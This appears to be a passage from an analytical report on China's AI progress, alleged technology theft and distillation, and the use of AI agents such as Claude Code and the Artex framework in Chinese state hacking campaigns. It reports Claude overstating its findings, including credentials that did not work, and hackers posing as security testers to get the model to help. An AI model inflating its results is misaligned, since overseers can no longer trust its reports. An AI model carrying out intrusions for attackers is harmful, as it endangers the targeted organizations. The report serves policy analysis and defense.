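Chinese companies also have their own researchers, published methods and computer chips. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a training method in which the model tries many solutions to problems with checkable answers and learns from the successful ones. Researchers elsewhere have since built on that method, which suggests that DeepSeek did more than copy others' work.

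Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work, while about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. FBI officials told reporters in July 2023 that American talent was among the things China most needed for AI, according to CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public*. That may still be true of the very top researchers, but hiring them is different from stealing technology.

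The same officials said that other countries also acquire American AI through legal methods, such as foreign investment. The US broadcaster VOA likewise reported that US officials believe much of China's progress rests on "stolen or otherwise acquired" technology. "Otherwise acquired" could include technology that was licensed, bought or learned about while earning a graduate degree.

Chips are another large part of the answer, because training a strong model takes thousands of them. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips and is the largest market for chipmaking equipment. It also found sophisticated smuggling networks. Smuggling breaks American export rules, but the buyers normally pay for the chips, so it fits poorly with Wray's account of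 an AI program built on theft. At the end of 2025, President Trump moved to let Nvidia sell China its H200 processors, which the Taipei Times described as about 18 months behind Nvidia's best.

Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI concluded in 2026 that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). That finding doesn't show how much of the progress came from copying American models and how much from Chinese researchers' own work. To measure this, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the American models' outputs and compare the results. Nobody has published such a test for the Chinese models in dispute.

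It therefore isn't possible to say what share of China's AI strength comes from theft. Distillation has probably saved several Chinese companies time and money, especially in coding and reasoning, but whether it counts as theft is disputed. Nobody has shown that the documents in the Ding case improved a Chinese model. Wray's loop begins with hacking, yet public evidence links almost none of China's AI strength to hacking, and none to the Equifax records. When he told a Davos audience in January 2023 that China's AI program was built on stolen material, ChatGPT was less than two months old and the main distillation allegations were still years away. He may have had classified evidence, but the public evidence since then mostly supports a different claim, that distillation helped Chinese companies develop AI.

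## Has AI made Chinese hacking more effective so far?

At Stanford in October 2023, Wray predicted that AI would help "junior varsity" attackers first and the best ones soon after, by finding software flaws, writing attack code and tailoring deceptive messages.

Wray repeated the forecast at a conference in New York in January 2024, a few weeks before the House hearing. He said the day when AI would help "black belt" adversaries was "coming fast", according to a transcript published by WCBE, an Ohio public radio station.

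Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly forecast that month that AI would increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, with unskilled attackers improving the most, from a low starting point. It also expected hackers to analyze stolen data faster and use it to train AI models, much as Wray had argued. In May 2025 the center added that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, because skilled people would still have to take part.

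Public reports now leave little doubt that Chinese state hackers use AI. How much more they achieve with it is harder to tell.

### From office assistant to operator

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five state hacking groups, two of them Chinese. The Chinese groups had used OpenAI's models to look up companies and security tools, fix code, translate technical papers and draft text probably meant for phishing. OpenAI judged that its models gave them only limited help beyond what ordinary tools offered. Google similarly found in January 2025 that government hackers worked faster with its Gemini models, but it did not see them doing anything new.

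In September 2025 Anthropic detected a more ambitious hacking campaign, which it described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run software, against about 30 organizations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins.

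People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and getting in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving.

If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings. It sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. The hackers had also automated some of the work, such as scanning, long before language models existed.

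Security researchers criticized the report because it gave no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that others could use to check the account or search their own networks. It also did not explain how Anthropic had linked the group to the Chinese state. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get such good results from models that often refused ordinary users' requests or failed to complete them. Anthropic also corrected its public summary, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

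The criticism about missing evidence still holds, but Tentler's doubt is now less convincing. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that two American models could carry out simulated network intrusions from start to finish without human help. By then it was no longer surprising that a model could do most of the work in a real intrusion.

### Artex and the campaigns of 2026

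In July 2026 a Chinese engineer released Artex, a free program that directs a team of AI agents through the stages of a break-in. The engineer presented it as a tool for defenders, who often attack their own networks to find weaknesses, but hackers soon adapted it. By the time the engineer removed the public code in October, copies were already circulating, and at least one Chinese company now sells access to a version, according to *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026).

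The security company CrowdStrike gives the most detailed account of a Chinese campaign using Artex in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). It reported that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had combined Artex with a DeepSeek model and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organizations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). One server running Artex attacked organizations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and a compromised interior ministry in the Middle East.

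According to Cornelißen (2026), in *ARTEX*, CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organizations. That is less than 5 percent of the targets, though CrowdStrike may have missed some victims. CrowdStrike thought the group was using Artex to gain more footholds in less time rather than to pursue a new mission.

Two hundred targets is not many by the standards of Chinese hacking. The 2021 Exchange hack reached far more, before ChatGPT existed. Ordinary software can attack a huge number of computers that share one flaw. An AI agent can look at each target separately, try another way in when one fails, and decide what to do next once inside. Hackers used to need a person for that, so the relevant comparison is with the number of networks a team could work through by hand. CrowdStrike's figures do not include that number for Vapor Panda before Artex.

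On 25 November Microsoft added two better-known Chinese state groups, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, to the list of Artex users. *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) also names North Korean groups. Microsoft found that the groups were using Artex to "accelerate their existing workflows". Greig reported Microsoft's estimate that Artex can go from a first look at a network to lasting, privileged access within minutes.

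Salt Typhoon matters for Wray's forecast because it is a highly skilled group. US agencies believe it broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies in 2024. If Microsoft is right, hackers at that level had taken up AI about three years after Wray spoke at Stanford, and if Anthropic's account is right, a professional Chinese group had done so after two.

CISA said in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving Artex and similar programs at U.S. federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It did not blame any country. It stressed that these programs do not change the methods hackers use or the flaws they exploit. People still choose the targets, but the programs let them attack more organizations, try more routes and move faster. Swiss, Italian and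 German authorities issued similar alerts, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026). The FBI first warned about Artex on 13 November and later extended its warning to the whole class of programs, according to *FBI warns autonomous AI frameworks target government* (Reyes, 2026).

On 4 December The New York Times reported that US officials suspected China-linked hackers of using Artex against several American agencies (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). According to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026), the hackers had most likely entered the FBI's National Crime Information Center, the Agriculture Department and an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyze public information. Officials had become "more confident" that the hackers were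 linked to China, but no agency had said so publicly. The Chinese embassy replied that Beijing opposes the use of cybersecurity to "smear China".

*China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials thought AI had probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. That would be a clear case of amplification. But it was unclear how serious the breaches were, or whether they were more than the opportunistic probing that hackers have done for years.

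These reports are also relevant to whether AI adds much when targets are already easy to enter, which the January 2024 hearing left undecided. So far, AI has helped most against such targets. Artex, for example, typically launches many attacks on known flaws that nobody has fixed.

### What speed costs the hackers

By default, Artex does not conceal its activity, and defenders can recognize it by sudden bursts of traffic from a single source, Greig reported. Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive cyber company Twenty, said that hackers who use such tools are "trading off on stealth" and on depth, according to Constantin.

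That makes Artex a poor fit for pre-positioning, which depends on staying unnoticed for years, because a flood of strange requests exposes the intruder. Hackers could instead use AI to break in quickly and leave the work of staying hidden to people. Anthropic found signs that the group in its 2025 report had passed its access on to other teams.

Investigators are more likely to catch a noisy AI program than a careful one, so the known cases may make AI hacking look clumsier than it is. Other uses may never be discovered, because an American AI company can watch the accounts on its own service but cannot see hackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers. CrowdStrike could recover records of what Vapor Panda's AI agents did because the group's server had at times exposed the records.

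Chinese hackers had caused great damage without AI. As far as early accounts show, Salt Typhoon's telecommunications campaign did not need it, and neither did Volt Typhoon. In *FBI tells telecom firms to boost network security* (Klepper, 2024), officials say the hackers took records of calls and texts from a large number of customers, and the content itself from a much smaller number, many of whom worked in government or politics. The officials recommended encryption and constant monitoring, and the article does not mention AI. It also covers another Chinese operation that had infected more than 200,000 cameras, routers and other devices.

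Hackers can use AI without anyone noticing, so the lack of any mention of AI in a news report is weak evidence that none was used. Still, the 2024 campaigns gave China access to private calls and critical infrastructure, and no campaign known to have used AI has clearly done more harm. AI has added speed and volume to a program that was already very effective.

### Whose AI is doing the amplifying?

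Wray and Nakasone described the AI behind foreign hacking differently. Wray spoke of a Chinese AI program built on theft. Nakasone, sitting beside him in New York in January 2024, said that America's adversaries were "all using U.S. AI models", according to the WCBE transcript. He took this as evidence that American companies made the best models.

The early cases fit Nakasone's picture. The Chinese groups that Microsoft and OpenAI exposed had used OpenAI's models, and the group in Anthropic's report used Claude while pretending to be security professionals testing their clients' defenses. These groups opened accounts and did not have to steal a model or build one from stolen data, so a country with no AI industry could have done the same.

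By 2026 the picture was mixed. In June researchers at the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that Chinese hackers had used against governments in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan and against financial companies on several continents. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the hackers used both Claude Code and a DeepSeek model, but does not link them to the Chinese state. Vapor Panda later used DeepSeek and a second model. Artex itself is Chinese, but it has no model of its own and works with whichever one the user connects.

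Vapor Panda is the closest thing to public evidence that Chinese hackers benefit from Chinese AI, the last step of Wray's loop. If DeepSeek distilled American models, they may have contributed some of the skill of the model used to attack those foreign ministries. Nobody knows how much, and Vapor Panda might have done equally well with another company's open-weight model.

Stealing an American company's model would be a more direct way for hackers to turn theft into better hacking, because they could use a leading model without an account that the company could close. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found Anthropic and OpenAI still vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by Chinese and other state hackers. According to AsiaOne, Anthropic replied that the RAND Corporation, a research organization, had made the assessments without access to its systems. The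 news report does not say that China has taken a model.

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, named two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He did not claim that anyone had used them against China. His comments suggest that Nakasone's view of who makes the best models still had support in Beijing, even as Chinese hackers were turning to Chinese models.

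### Attackers, defenders and headcount

Defenders use AI too. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyze the data from the 2025 campaign. *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that takes an article about a new threat and works out where a customer is exposed, how to detect an attack and what to fix first. Microsoft is promoting its own product, so this is better evidence that such tools exist than of how well they work.

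To see how AI could change the 50-to-1 ratio, suppose there are 50,000 attackers and 1,000 defenders, and each person does one unit of work a day.

| Case | Attackers' output | Defenders' output | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 to 1 | 49,000 |
| AI triples everyone's output | 150,000 | 3,000 | 50 to 1 | 147,000 |
| Attackers gain threefold, defenders sixfold | 150,000 | 6,000 | 25 to 1 | 144,000 |

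If AI triples everyone's output, the ratio stays at 50 to 1, but the attackers' lead grows from 49,000 units to 147,000. If the defenders' output grows sixfold while the attackers' triples, the ratio falls to 25 to 1, but the lead is still almost three times what it was without AI. Whether the defenders are better off depends on whether the ratio or the lead determines their success.

Neither number predicts damage, because attacks and defenses can't be compared one for one. One worker who fixes a known flaw can stop any number of automated attempts to exploit it, but an attacker needs only one way in, and AI can try far more of them. Nakasone told the New York audience that the United States would never match China's number of hackers and should care about its advantage in quality instead. If AI makes good work easier to copy, more defenders could gain that advantage, but attackers can copy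 good work too.

The example assumes that AI makes each worker more productive. AI that works without much supervision changes the calculation, because it substitutes for workers. Suppose the attackers keep their 50,000 people and add 100,000 AI agents, each of which does one person's work, while the defenders keep their 1,000 people and add 99,000 agents. The attackers then have the equivalent of 150,000 workers and the defenders 100,000, so the ratio drops from 50:1 to 1.5:1, even though the attackers added slightly more agents.

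In that world, the number and quality of agents each side can run would matter more than the size of its hacking staff. That number and quality depend on access to strong models and computing power. The 80 to 90 percent estimate in Anthropic's report suggests that hacking has started moving this way, although people still chose the targets and checked Claude's work for mistakes.

This could favor American defenders, who can buy the best American models openly, while Chinese hackers must disguise their accounts or use whatever models they can get elsewhere. But some organizations that need the agents, such as small water utilities, may not be able to pay for many of them or have the staff to install the fixes they recommend.
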